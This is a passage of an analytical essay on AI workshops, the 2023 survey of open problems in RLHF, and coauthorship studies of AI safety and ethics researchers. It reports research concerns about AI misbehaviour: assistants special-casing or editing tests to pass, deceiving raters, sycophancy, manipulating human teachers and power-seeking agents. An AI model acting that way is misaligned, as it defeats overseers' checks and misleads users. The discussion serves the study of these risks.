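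The call for papers lists safety as one of these signals, alongside efficiency and latency. This makes sense for a robot, because a developer can count its collisions. It is less clear what to measure in a system that might conceal its intentions, because the harm might not appear in the data until it is too late to train against it.

World feedback partly addresses the worry that models will deceive raters. A programming assistant that has to pass tests isn't rewarded for merely claiming to have fixed the bug, but it may still be rewarded for special-casing the tests, or for changing them if it has access. The catastrophic-risk community has long worried about such reward hacking, and Sun and Song included AI alignment among the fields they invited, so the workshop gave the two groups a subject in common.

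### More safety, or a new name for tuning?

Organizers mentioned safety research in their invitations more often after the middle of 2023. The Honolulu organizers did not mention it that July, the instruction-tuning organizers did in December, and the human-feedback workshop listed it among its topics in both 2024 and 2025. The speakers do not show the same trend. Safety researchers made up four of the eight speakers and panellists at the human-feedback workshop in 2024, but only Casper clearly fits that description among the seven in 2025. The four speakers planned for *Pluralistic Alignment* in 2026 included Kasirzadeh, who has also written about existential risk, but nobody invited mainly for technical safety work. There were so few speakers, and a new team of organizers nearly every time, that one or two people accepting an invitation could have changed the pattern.

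The change in vocabulary is clearer. In 2025, 19 of the 68 papers at the human-feedback workshop had a form of "align" in their titles. Some concerned institutions or moral development, but many used the word for a stage of training or a mathematical operation. One paper aligned image generators by constrained optimization, and another aligned representations of artistic style to sort works into clusters. Chen and colleagues wrote that large models need extensive alignment to human preferences before deployment. In this sense, alignment is a step in production that a developer can complete on schedule and check against held-out comparisons.

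## The 2023 survey of RLHF's open problems and how it was written

In July 2023, the month of ICML's two human-feedback workshops in Honolulu, Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and 30 coauthors released a long survey of problems with RLHF. They reviewed more than 250 papers and concluded that some of the problems have no full solution within RLHF. Their author list included roboticists who study human preferences and people who worry about losing control of advanced AI, so the survey is good evidence that members of these groups could write together. It is much weaker evidence that workshops brought them together, because they seem to have met mainly through universities, student groups and earlier joint papers.

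### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues sort the problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy, with a few more that come from training the reward model and the policy together. They call a problem tractable if developers could solve it by doing RLHF better. They call it fundamental if solving it completely would require a method other than RLHF, so developers have to avoid it or compensate for it with other safeguards.

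| Source of the problem | Tractable | Fundamental | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | People cannot judge work that is too hard for them |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | A policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |
| Joint training | 2 | 0 | Errors in the reward model build up over time |
| Total | 13 | 10 | |

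Mode collapse, in which a model's answers become less varied, is one of the tractable problems. A base model's answers vary roughly as its training text does, but reinforcement learning can make a model almost always choose an answer that scores only slightly higher than the others, as in the example of the bluffing assistant. The survey cites evidence that models tuned with RLHF expressed a narrow range of political views, and that tuning made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

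Less variety is sometimes an improvement. An assistant that is 90 percent sure the answer is "yes" should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times and "no" once. But a developer who wants a balance of men and women in a model's stories needs to restore that variety. The survey calls the loss of variety a tractable problem because developers can change the training objective to aim for a chosen mix of outputs without changing the rest of RLHF.

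One of the fundamental problems is that comparisons do not record how strongly people prefer something. In the survey's example, raters always see that answers of type A are worth 1. They recognize answers of type B as worth 10 in 40 percent of cases, but in the other 60 percent they think B is worth nothing. A therefore wins 60 percent of the comparisons, which puts it ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, under the Bradley–Terry model. Yet B is worth 4 on average even if the answers they dismiss really are worthless.

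Numerical ratings would reveal B's advantage, but they take more effort, and people use them inconsistently. Nils Wilde, Erdem Bıyık and two coauthors tried a slider that let people show how strongly they preferred one option, which required a more complicated model of each rater. The survey treats this tradeoff between detailed feedback and easily collected feedback as unavoidable. But a developer who pays for ratings or slider responses is still using RLHF, so the difficulty looks more like added effort and expense than a limit on the method.

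They have a stronger case when a model does work that people cannot evaluate. Better pay, training or quality control would reduce careless mistakes but would not let a rater reliably check a superhuman answer. Developers could give raters an AI assistant, or let an AI system provide the feedback. But in three experiments covered by the survey, AI feedback differed from human judgments up to 10, 22 and 46 percent of the time. Developers would also need a way to know that the assistant was aligned.

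The survey describes its distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and five of its 23 classifications as marginal. It also notes that the difficulty of representing a diverse society limits AI alignment in general, so replacing RLHF would not remove it. Similarly, every machine learning system can meet situations unlike its training data. The ten fundamental problems therefore include some that RLHF creates and others that it fails to solve, and only those it creates are reasons to prefer another method.

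### How the two literatures fit together

The survey's discussion of the reward model shows most clearly how results from preference learning and safety research depend on each other. It begins with questions familiar to the Honolulu organizers. People's choices depend on context, change over time, and do not follow the simple statistical models that researchers use. Raters also disagree. Three teams building language models reported agreement rates between 63 and 77 percent, either among raters or between raters and researchers. Modelling several groups of raters is one remedy, but Zhibing Zhao, Peter Piech and Lirong Xia proved that binary preferences cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context.

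Even with perfect labels, many different reward functions can fit the same data. Some of them give high scores to unwanted behaviour that never came up during data collection.

This gets worse during training, when reinforcement learning exploits the reward model's mistakes. Without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found in a set of test environments that reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable. A statistical error that looks minor at first can therefore become a safety problem as systems improve. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild conditions, developers should expect reward hacking by default.

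The connection is looser in the survey's discussion of power. The survey lists as a fundamental problem that optimal reinforcement-learning agents tend to seek power, since power helps with many goals. It supports this largely with theoretical work on optimal or trained agents. For language models, it gives the example of a question-answering system with an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics, and it mentions sycophancy. But a tuned chatbot is not an optimal agent, and flattering users is very different from seeking power over them. A preference-learning researcher could accept all of the survey's claims about reward models and still doubt its claim about power-seeking.

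The survey also covers concerns from the AI ethics community. Developers usually treat disagreement among raters as noise, so the majority wins and smaller groups may lose out. The survey mentions that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for emotionally demanding work, and argues that researchers should not choose human subjects just because they are available or cheap.

### What companies should disclose

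After the technical problems, the authors propose 11 kinds of information that companies should give to the public or to auditors when they use RLHF in high-stakes systems. Many of these correspond to problems in the survey. For example:

- how the company chose and trained its raters, which could reveal that they were unrepresentative or unqualified
- how the reward model handled disagreement, which would show whether the company had treated minority views as noise
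- whether evaluators had tested the policy for risky capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people
- how the company planned to detect and correct failures after release.

They would allow private disclosure to auditors where publication might help others misuse the technology. They leave specific policies to later work, so an auditor can learn from the list what to ask for, but not how to compel a company to answer. When a reader asked online whether transparency mattered more for RLHF than for other safety methods, one author agreed that the main advantages of transparency were not unique to RLHF, but pointed out that some of the listed details were specific to it.

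The survey also recommends several layers of protection, including adversarial testing, outside audits and research into how models work internally. These layers help only if they fail in different ways, which the survey acknowledges may be hard to arrange because many of RLHF's problems affect other methods too.

### The 32 authors

According to the contribution notes, Casper and Davies were the central writers and organizers, 25 people contributed to writing and planning, and Bıyık, Anca Dragan, David Krueger, Dorsa Sadigh and Hadfield-Menell were advisors.

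Nearly all of these 32 people listed a university, so their affiliations are a poor guide to the community they belonged to. Eleven were at MIT or Harvard, and most of the others were at Berkeley, Cambridge or ETH Zurich. The two clearest exceptions are Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that ran safety courses.

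Several contributors to the survey had already studied how machines learn from people, though not necessarily for the same reasons. Bıyık had written a doctoral thesis on learning preferences for autonomous systems, and had worked with Sadigh on how a robot can choose questions that people find easy to answer. David Lindner had coauthored a paper on why the usual statistical model of human choice is inadequate. Tomasz Korbak and Scheurer had trained language models on written feedback.

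Other contributors had worked on risks from advanced systems. Krueger had written a research agenda on "human existential safety" with Andrew Critch. He had also worked with Lauro Langosco and Jacob Pfau, both contributors to the survey, on agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. Casper had written about weaknesses that might remain even in superintelligent systems. *Stephen Casper* (2025), a conference biography from SCAI, lists a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute and earlier work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley.

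Thomas Krendl Gilbert was probably closest to the ethics community. The survey cites a paper Gilbert coauthored on hard choices in AI development for the claim that a system cannot align with several groups whose views conflict.

Several authors could be counted as both safety and preference-learning researchers. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two coauthors introduced a mathematical game in which a person and a robot both pursue the person's goals, but only the person knows what they are. The game is both a way to study preference learning and a proposal for making machines safe. Rachel Freedman studied how to learn from raters with different expertise and how a system goes wrong when it misunderstands the options a rater had in mind. Krueger helped write a 2018 agenda for aligning agents through reward models. Any count of safety authors and preference-learning authors would depend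 heavily on how these people were classified.

Bıyık and Sadigh, both advisors, are the clearest examples of preference-learning specialists from outside the safety community. The notes do not show how much they shaped the text, but both put their names to a survey that lists power-seeking among RLHF's fundamental problems.

### How the collaboration began

Casper, one of the two lead writers, already worked with one advisor, Hadfield-Menell, as a doctoral student in his research group at MIT. The acknowledgements list six people who gave feedback and two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, but no workshop. The credit to the student groups fits the large number of authors from Harvard and MIT, including one lead writer at each.

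Many of the other authors had also written together before. The survey cites earlier papers by Bıyık and Sadigh, by Sadigh and Dragan, and by Dragan and Hadfield-Menell. Micah Carroll had coauthored one paper with Dragan and Hadfield-Menell and another with Krueger. Joint papers therefore connected all five advisors before the survey appeared. Three of the survey's authors had also organized a NeurIPS workshop together in 2017, so their acquaintance is hard to trace to any event in 2022 or 2023.

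The survey was released in July 2023, too early to have come out of the Honolulu workshops on 28 and 29 July, and five months before SoLaR. Three of SoLaR's organizers co-wrote the survey and three more are thanked in it, so the survey may have contributed more to the workshop than the reverse.

The most likely earlier influence on the survey is the NeurIPS safety workshop of December 2022. Krueger and Sadigh both spoke there, and the Algorithmic Alignment Group lists a best paper award at the workshop for Casper, Kaivalya Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell. The survey cites at least five papers from the workshop, including the study of raters with different expertise, the paper on reward models that fail to train new agents, and the attack on a superhuman Go program.

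But the survey authors probably did not need the workshop to find these papers. They helped write four of the five. The fifth is by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, and Skalse had already written a paper on reward hacking with Krueger and another survey author, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. The workshop gave existing collaborators a place to show work they later cited. It may also have led to new conversations, but the citations aren't evidence of any.

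A detailed critique of RLHF that Segerie published online before the survey contributed more directly. The survey team paid attention to it when they designed their own critique, and Segerie then became a co-author. No conference had an obvious role in this.

### "Capabilities capture"

The authors made a sharper criticism when they announced the survey on forums that the catastrophic-risk community reads. They wrote that RLHF seemed to have undergone a sort of "capabilities capture," meaning that a technique intended as a step towards more robust alignment methods had become more important for making AI systems capable than for making them safe.

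They contrasted this with RLHF's original purpose, as described by Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argues that it is hard to work productively on more difficult alignment problems "without first implementing basic solutions." On this view, RLHF was meant as preparation for methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a hard question.

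"Capture" is only partly the right word, because it suggests that outsiders took the technique over. Christiano recalls that the team at OpenAI polished the method until it seemed ready for production, and that some members then started applying it to products. He still thought the early work had significant value overall. The developers had wanted people to use RLHF, and the dispute is about whether wide use led to the harder safety research that was supposed to follow.

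On 15 September 2023, Casper published a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Casper and colleagues drop the phrase "capabilities capture" and instead observe that RLHF's most prominent effects have been on capabilities, adding that they "do not argue that this is good or bad." A sentence about improving the "AI safety community's" understanding now refers to the "AI community's," but the technical claims are unchanged. Either Casper's view had softened or the wording was meant for the institute's readers, who are mostly interested in AI ethics.

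At the end, Casper reported being less sure, after studying RLHF for longer, that its use in deployed models was a sign of a healthy field focused on safety. The companies' own evaluations before release had missed many failures, such as leaks of private information and successful jailbreaks. Casper thought the stakes were fairly low for chatbots but worried about more advanced systems.

### Publication and reception

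The survey appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in December 2023 and received the journal's Survey Certification. TMLR accepts submissions all year and gives more weight to technical correctness than to subjective judgements of significance. It says this helps it publish work on topics that mainstream venues may not yet accept.

Casper and colleagues then presented the survey as a poster at ICLR 2025, nearly two years after its release. It probably got there through the journal. In 2024, ICLR had invited presentations of some specially recognized TMLR papers, and it may have done something similar in 2025. The survey therefore did not need a workshop to reach a main conference.

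Kaufmann and colleagues, who work on preference learning, cite the survey by Casper's group in their own survey of RLHF, which covers robotics and control as well as language models. They mention the worry that an agent might manipulate its human teacher or exploit mistakes in human judgement, and refer readers to Casper's group for the details. They say the earlier survey covers reward models and feedback beyond comparisons, but omits mathematical theory and the collection of labels. They recommend it as further reading for people who have already learned the subject from their own survey.

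This citation is substantive. Viktor Bengs, one of the four authors, had also helped organize the Honolulu workshop, whose call did not mention safety. But the citation also keeps the two subjects separate, since Kaufmann and colleagues explain how to learn from feedback and leave most of the arguments against relying on it to others.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) cite the survey only in passing in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They ask why direct preference optimization works better when a model trains on comparisons between its own latest answers, and show that each round of training can make the next round's comparisons more informative. With large enough batches, the model approaches its target exponentially fast in the number of rounds, while methods restricted to answers from the original model learn more slowly.

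Kim and colleagues cite the survey once in their introduction, with two other papers, to support the point that repeated training on signals from the same AI annotator can lead to overfitting. They then assume that a single reward function explains all the preferences and that the annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. These are close to the assumptions that the survey treats as fundamentally wrong for human values. Their theorem explains how quickly training reaches its target, but it does not address whether the target is worth reaching, which is the survey's main question.

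These two papers show that a citation count would be misleading, because it would give equal weight to a paper that refers readers to the survey for the safety debate and one that cites it for a technical hazard. They are too few to show how the field as a whole used the survey.

### Later papers with many authors

Some of the same people went on to write other broad research agendas, including *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which covers language models in general rather than one training method. Usman Anwar, a contributor to the 2023 survey, was its lead author, and Krueger was its last. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it among Casper's papers. Other coauthors included the language researcher Yejin Choi and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

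In 2026 Casper led another paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, about models whose parameters anyone can download. Like the RLHF survey, it appeared in TMLR. dblp's *Stephen Casper* page lists 22 authors for the paper, and only Casper and Hadfield-Menell had also written the 2023 survey. The new coauthors included Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Shayne Longpre.

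Casper also worked on documents meant for policymakers. *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, a biography from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes Casper as a writer for the International AI Safety Report and a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. A lead writer who has already coordinated 32 people can invite the next group directly, and people are more likely to accept if the first paper is well known. Workshops may have helped Casper learn whom to ask, but author lists don't show how people were invited.

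## Who appears in more than one community: author overlap and coauthorship networks

Few people took part in more than one of the main collaborations of 2023. SoLaR, the RLHF survey and the preference-learning workshop in Honolulu together involved about 490 authors and organizers. Eighteen of them took part in two of the three, and none in all three. In a much larger study of coauthorship, Roytburg and Miller found a divide between AI safety and AI ethics. But they counted preference tuning as safety, so their study can't show whether people who tune models write papers with people who fear a catastrophe.

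### Three lists of names

ICML's programme for the Honolulu workshop lists 181 authors on 41 papers, which makes 186 people with the five organizers. For SoLaR, NeurIPS's programme lists authors for about 50 of the 60 accepted papers, which makes nearly 290 people with the organizers. The survey has 32 authors.

| Lists compared | Shared names | Share of first list | Share of second list |
|---|---|---|---|
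| Honolulu workshop and SoLaR | 8 | 4% | 3% |
| SoLaR and the survey | 9 | 3% | 28% |
| Honolulu workshop and the survey | 1 | 1% | 3% |

Six of the eight names that appear at both workshops are from one team. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell, Stefano Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn presented direct preference optimization in Honolulu and had a paper at SoLaR with a seventh author, Charlotte Nicks. Jakob Foerster helped organize SoLaR and had a paper in Honolulu. The eighth name, Jason Lee, is common enough that it could belong to two people.

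SoLaR and the survey share more people relative to the survey's size. Usman Anwar, David Krueger and Xin Chen organized SoLaR and wrote or advised on the survey. Javier Rando, Tomasz Korbak, Jacob Pfau, Anand Siththaranjan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tony Wang had papers at SoLaR.

Matching by name can miss real overlaps and produce false ones. The SoLaR programme misspells Siththaranjan, so an exact-match search would miss one of the nine. Wang is probably a correct match, because one of Wang's SoLaR coauthors, Kaivalya Hariharan, had won a prize with two of the survey's authors a year earlier. Chen is harder to confirm, because Casper and colleagues list Xin Chen at ETH Zurich but the SoLaR programme gives no affiliations. They are probably the same person, since five other SoLaR organizers either worked on the survey or are thanked in it. Without Chen, the overlap would be eight people,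 or a quarter of the survey's authors.

Anca Dragan, an advisor on the survey, is the only name it shares with the Honolulu list, and had two papers there.

Some overlap would happen by chance. If each list were a random draw from 20,690 people, the number of authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, the two workshops would share 2.6 people on average, SoLaR and the survey 0.4, and Honolulu and the survey 0.3. SoLaR and the survey share nine people, far more than the 0.4 expected by chance. The two workshops share eight, but this is weaker evidence of a link because six of them were a team that worked on direct preference optimization, so they amount to roughly one connection. The size of the pool is also a guess, and a smaller one would make more overlap likely.

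### Speakers, and later workshops

The lists leave out invited speakers, who account for some of the clearest links. Counting Dorsa Sadigh, who spoke in Honolulu and advised on the survey, would raise the overlap between those two from one to two. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) also lists Sadigh, Sharon Li and Bo Li as the panellists at the 2022 safety workshop. Two of the survey's authors, Dragan and Andi Peng, were among the six organizers of the second human-feedback workshop in Honolulu.

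The overlap with preference learning grew after the survey. At the 2024 workshop on models of human feedback, three of the eight speakers and panellists (Hadfield-Menell, Krueger and David Lindner) had coauthored the survey. In 2025 Dragan and Micah Carroll helped organize the next edition, and Stephen Casper was on its panel. Six of the survey's 32 authors had a visible role in that series within two years. This is better evidence of contact between the two communities than the 2023 lists, but the group is small, and several of its members had studied preferences for years.

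If a person's name appears on two workshop programmes, each venue accepted their work or asked for their help. The person may not have attended, because one author can present a paper for all its coauthors. The overlap also doesn't show what the person cares about. The team behind direct preference optimization had work at SoLaR, which welcomed research on safety but also on privacy, bias and many other topics. SoLaR's organizers did not ask authors about catastrophic risk.

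### Measuring separation in a network of six authors

A coauthorship network can show more than a list of names because it records who wrote with whom. Suppose there are three safety authors, A, B and C, and three ethics authors, D, E and F. Within each group, every pair has written a paper together. The only paper with authors from both groups is by C and D.

Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. Six of the network's seven ties do, so its homophily is 86 percent.

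Bridge concentration is the share of shortest paths between the groups that run through a few well-connected authors. A safety author can be paired with an ethics author in nine ways. For example, the shortest path from A to F takes three steps and goes through C and D. C and D have the most coauthors, and all nine shortest paths include at least one of them, counting endpoints, so the concentration is 100 percent.

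Reachability is the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps. For cross-group pairs, it is 56 percent (five of nine) within two steps.

These numbers mean little without a null model, which is a version of the network with the supposed cause removed. One kind keeps every tie and assigns the three "safety" labels at random, which can be done in 20 ways. Average homophily falls to 40 percent, so the 86 percent does reflect a division between the groups. Bridge concentration falls only from 100 to 87 percent, because C and D sit in the middle of the network and most paths run through them whatever labels people have.

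The other kind rewires the ties but keeps each person's number of coauthors the same. For example, it might replace the ties A–B and E–F with A–E and B–F. Homophily then drops to 4/7, or 57 percent. Rewiring shows how much of a result is due to some people having more coauthors than others.

### How Roytburg and Miller labelled papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 venues. Four of the venues were general AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and five focused on language processing. The other three specialize in ethics, fairness or security.

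They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831 papers. In a test on 225 papers labelled by hand, the search found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but it had false-positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. They therefore used a language model to check each remaining title and abstract and keep only papers mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with nearly all of them.

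Keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics. Each paper's score is the number of safety terms divided by the number of all matching terms. A score of 1 is pure safety, 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and is mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. The safety terms include "existential risk" and "reward hacking", but also "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a fairness paper whose abstract mentions testing could count as mixed.

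Authors received a score in the same way, based on all their papers. The network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 51 percent of them were mixed, compared with fewer than 10 percent of papers. The share is higher for authors because someone with nine safety papers and one on fairness counts as mixed. Even so, it suggests that the two communities are not completely separate.

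### Most coauthors are on the same side

The table sets the main results beside those from the six-author network. The dash marks a figure that Roytburg and Miller do not report.

| Measure | Six authors | Six authors, labels shuffled | Study | Study, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | 86% | 40% | 83.1% | – |
| Shortest cross-group paths through the top authors | 100% | 87% | 58.0% | 52.9% |
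| Cross-group pairs within reach | 56% | 73% | 16.9% | 21.5% |

"Top authors" means C and D in the small network and the best-connected 1 percent of authors in the study. "Within reach" means at most two steps away in the small network and at most five in the study.

Homophily is the strongest evidence of a divide. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of ties joined people on the same side, and that neither null model was likely to produce so high a figure. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' ties were to other safety authors, and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' ties were to other ethics authors. These three figures are consistent with 47 percent of ties being within safety, 36 percent within ethics and 17 percent between them. If everyone had kept the same number of coauthors but found them at random, about 49 percent of ties would have been between the two sides,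 about three times the actual share.

But it is unclear whom the study counted on each side. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Under their scoring rule, a purely safety author can never have written with a purely ethics author, because their joint paper would need to score both 1 and 0. In the network of six, the paper by C and D must make at least one of them mixed. If only pure authors counted, no ties would cross and homophily would be 100 percent. The 17 percent of ties that do cross must therefore involve mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they assigned those authors to a side.

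The scoring also inflates homophily, because a joint paper both creates a tie between two authors and makes their scores more alike. Two doctoral students who wrote all their papers in the collection together will always get the same label. Shuffling labels among authors separates such pairs, so the null model has too little homophily and the real network looks more divided by comparison. A stricter test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' scores. I expect the divide would remain, given how few ties cross it, but would look smaller.

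Papers with many authors also have a disproportionate effect. A paper with n authors creates n(n−1)/2 ties, so a three-author paper creates three. The RLHF survey, with 32 authors, would have added 496, but it is not in the collection because it appeared in a journal outside the 12 venues.

The people with the most coauthors accounted for a disproportionate share of coauthorship between communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 85.8 percent, and when they removed 400, it reached 90.7 percent.

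### Bridges are concentrated, but so is the whole network

Roytburg and Miller's other main claim is that contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people. The 1 percent of authors with the most coauthors, about 46 people, are on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides. With the "safety" and "ethics" labels shuffled, the figure is 52.9 percent, so about nine tenths of the concentration doesn't depend on the labels. The remaining five percentage points are statistically significant but small. For the top 5 percent of authors, the difference is smaller, at 88.1 percent against 86.4 percent with shuffled labels.

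Rewiring the network lowers the figure for the top 1 percent to 38.3 percent, so the real network is more centralized than the authors' numbers of coauthors alone would make it. Laboratories and long-running teams, which exist in every field, could explain the difference, so it isn't evidence of a special shortage of people who connect safety with ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's figures also only partly support their claim that the network is fragile. They write that connectivity falls much faster than in the null models when they remove the best-connected authors. After they removed 50 people, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell by 45 points, against 39 with shuffled labels and 35 with rewiring. But for the top 5 percent, removing 200 people cut the share by 37 points, less than in either null model (39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewiring).

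The results on distance also show a weaker divide than the word "schism" suggests. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. Cross-group paths were longer, too, when Roytburg and Miller treated frequent coauthors as closer together. However, only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five steps, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be that close to a random safety author than to another random ethics author. This is probably because safety authors are more tightly connected to one another, with 23.6 percent of pairs connected within five steps, so a tie to one of them leads quickly to many others. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs on the same side was no longer statistically significant.

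### Why safety and ethics are the wrong two groups here

Even a flawless version of this study would leave the main question open. "Human feedback" is one of its safety terms, so an ordinary paper on RLHF tends to count as safety regardless of its authors' views on extinction risk. Suppose that in the network of six, A tunes chatbots while B and C worry about losing control of AI. A's ties to B and C are the kind of contact the workshops might have encouraged, but the study would count both as ties within safety. More such collaboration would therefore raise homophily and make the field look more divided.

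The collection also omits most papers from the workshops described so far, and the version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 still lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

A newer count suggests that the missing year matters a great deal. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML in 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and 59 percent of the safety papers from those six years appeared in 2025.

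Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition of safety, limited to highly capable systems and risks such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety met this definition. Another 31 percent fell into a category for the reliability and explanation of ordinary models, and 32 percent into general machine learning. The two classifications agreed far more on ethics, at 81 percent. A coauthorship network built on Silva and Oduro's definition of safety would have a very different safety side, though neither definition is the correct one.

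### Studies that come closer

Silva and Oduro's categories also come closer to separating preference tuning from catastrophic risk. Of 2,182 safety papers, 398 were mainly about alignment training, which probably covers most of the preference tuning that counted as safety. Only 28 were about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, the control of untrustworthy models, or biological risk. Those 28 papers understate the size of the catastrophic-risk community, whose members also work on interpretability (761 papers) and scalable oversight (113). Still, given the imbalance, most people who published on alignment training probably did not also publish on the risks this community discusses most. This is an inference, because Silva and Oduro counted papers without tracing who wrote them.

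A second study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), examined whether ethics and safety papers engage with each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and used a language model to rate how far each one discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the ratings also catch technical papers that had no reason to mention the other field, so the label is harsher than the evidence supports. Agreement on a checked sample was only moderate until the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

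Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 10 percent of papers that didn't engage with the other field dealt with learning rewards or values. Of the 163 papers that did engage, 59 joined the problems of safety and ethics constructively, and 25 percent of these dealt with learning rewards or values. Another 32 attacked the other field's approach, and the share among them was 38 percent. Some of the constructive papers used reward models to study whose values a system should follow, while some of the papers that attacked the other field denied that conflicting values could be combined into one target. None of these 91 papers dealt with robustness to adversaries, the main subject of the 2022 safety workshop. Preference learning therefore seems to be a topic on which safety and ethics researchers read each other's work and quite often disagree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined texts and deliberately left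 relations between the communities to sociologists and anthropologists.

A third project, *What holds AI safety together?*, maps people, but only within AI safety. A group of social science doctoral students built coauthorship networks from 200 safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. Universities were the most central institutions, the leading companies were surprisingly insular, and a small group of researchers with several affiliations kept the network connected. These results are provisional because the students were still asking readers to help check the data. The results fit the RLHF survey, whose authors were nearly all at universities.

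The missing study would link author names to categories like Silva and Oduro's and include workshop papers. It could then count how many people have published on both preference tuning and catastrophic risk, and how often specialists in one write with specialists in the other. Much of the material already exists. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, and Silva and Oduro intend to release their labels and extend their work to journals and workshops. Motives would still be hard to code, because a researcher who fears extinction may write an abstract about reward models without mentioning extinction.

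## Whether taking part changed what researchers studied or believed

Nobody has shown that a workshop at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR led people who tune language models to start working on catastrophic risk. The closest evidence comes from interviews with machine learning researchers in 2022. Months later, about half of the researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent reported doing something new at work. But those interviews were long private conversations, and most people have much less discussion than that at a workshop. Surveys show that many authors at these conferences take extreme risks seriously, but they already did before most of the safety workshops were held.

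### From attending to changing direction

Suppose a doctoral student working on direct preference optimization submits a paper to a safety workshop. Several things have to happen before we can say the workshop changed the student's research.

| Step | Evidence that would show it | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| The student takes part | Accepted papers, attendance lists | Programmes, but few attendance records |
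| The student meets people worried about catastrophe, or hears their arguments | Records of talks attended and conversations | Programmes that list safety researchers as speakers |
| The student changes topic, coauthors or opinions | Publications and survey answers from before and after | Scattered individual histories |
| The workshop caused the change | A comparison with similar people who stayed away, or the student's own account | Almost none |

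A study of individual histories should fix its list of names in advance, because people who changed their research or views are easier to remember than those who didn't. The preference-learning workshop in Honolulu in July 2023 provides one such list. It had five organizers, including Viktor Bengs and Aadirupa Saha. Charlie Hou and William Knox were each first author on one of two papers that ICML scheduled in separate slots, apparently as contributed talks.

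Of these seven, Saha had the most visible later contact with safety researchers, as an organizer of the 2024 workshop on models of human feedback. But that workshop was mainly about unrealistic models of human raters, a subject a bandit specialist might have taken up anyway. Bengs coauthored Kaufmann and colleagues' survey of RLHF, which cites the survey by Casper's group. Bengs evidently knew of the safety research but kept to the subject of learning from feedback.

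The workshop records don't show whether the other five changed direction. To find out, someone would have to read what each published before and after 2023, then ask them about their reasons.

Even complete histories would show little about the effect of safety arguments, because the Honolulu programme included so few of them. The Honolulu participants would be more useful as a comparison group for authors at the 2024 human-feedback workshop. If the 2024 authors later wrote about deception or loss of control much more often than they did, that would be only weak evidence of an effect, since people who answer a call with "AI Alignment" in its title may already be inclined to write about those subjects.

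Some people not on this list who are known to have changed jobs were concerned about AI safety long before. David Krueger, one of SoLaR's organizers, had coauthored a research agenda on existential safety before SoLaR existed. By September 2026 he was chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit working on large-scale AI risks, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Anca Dragan's work on machine safety also predates her job at Google DeepMind by years. Julian Michael did move from language processing to alignment, but ChatGPT was disrupting all of language processing at the time.

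### What a conversation can change

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that 76 percent had heard of AI safety and 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

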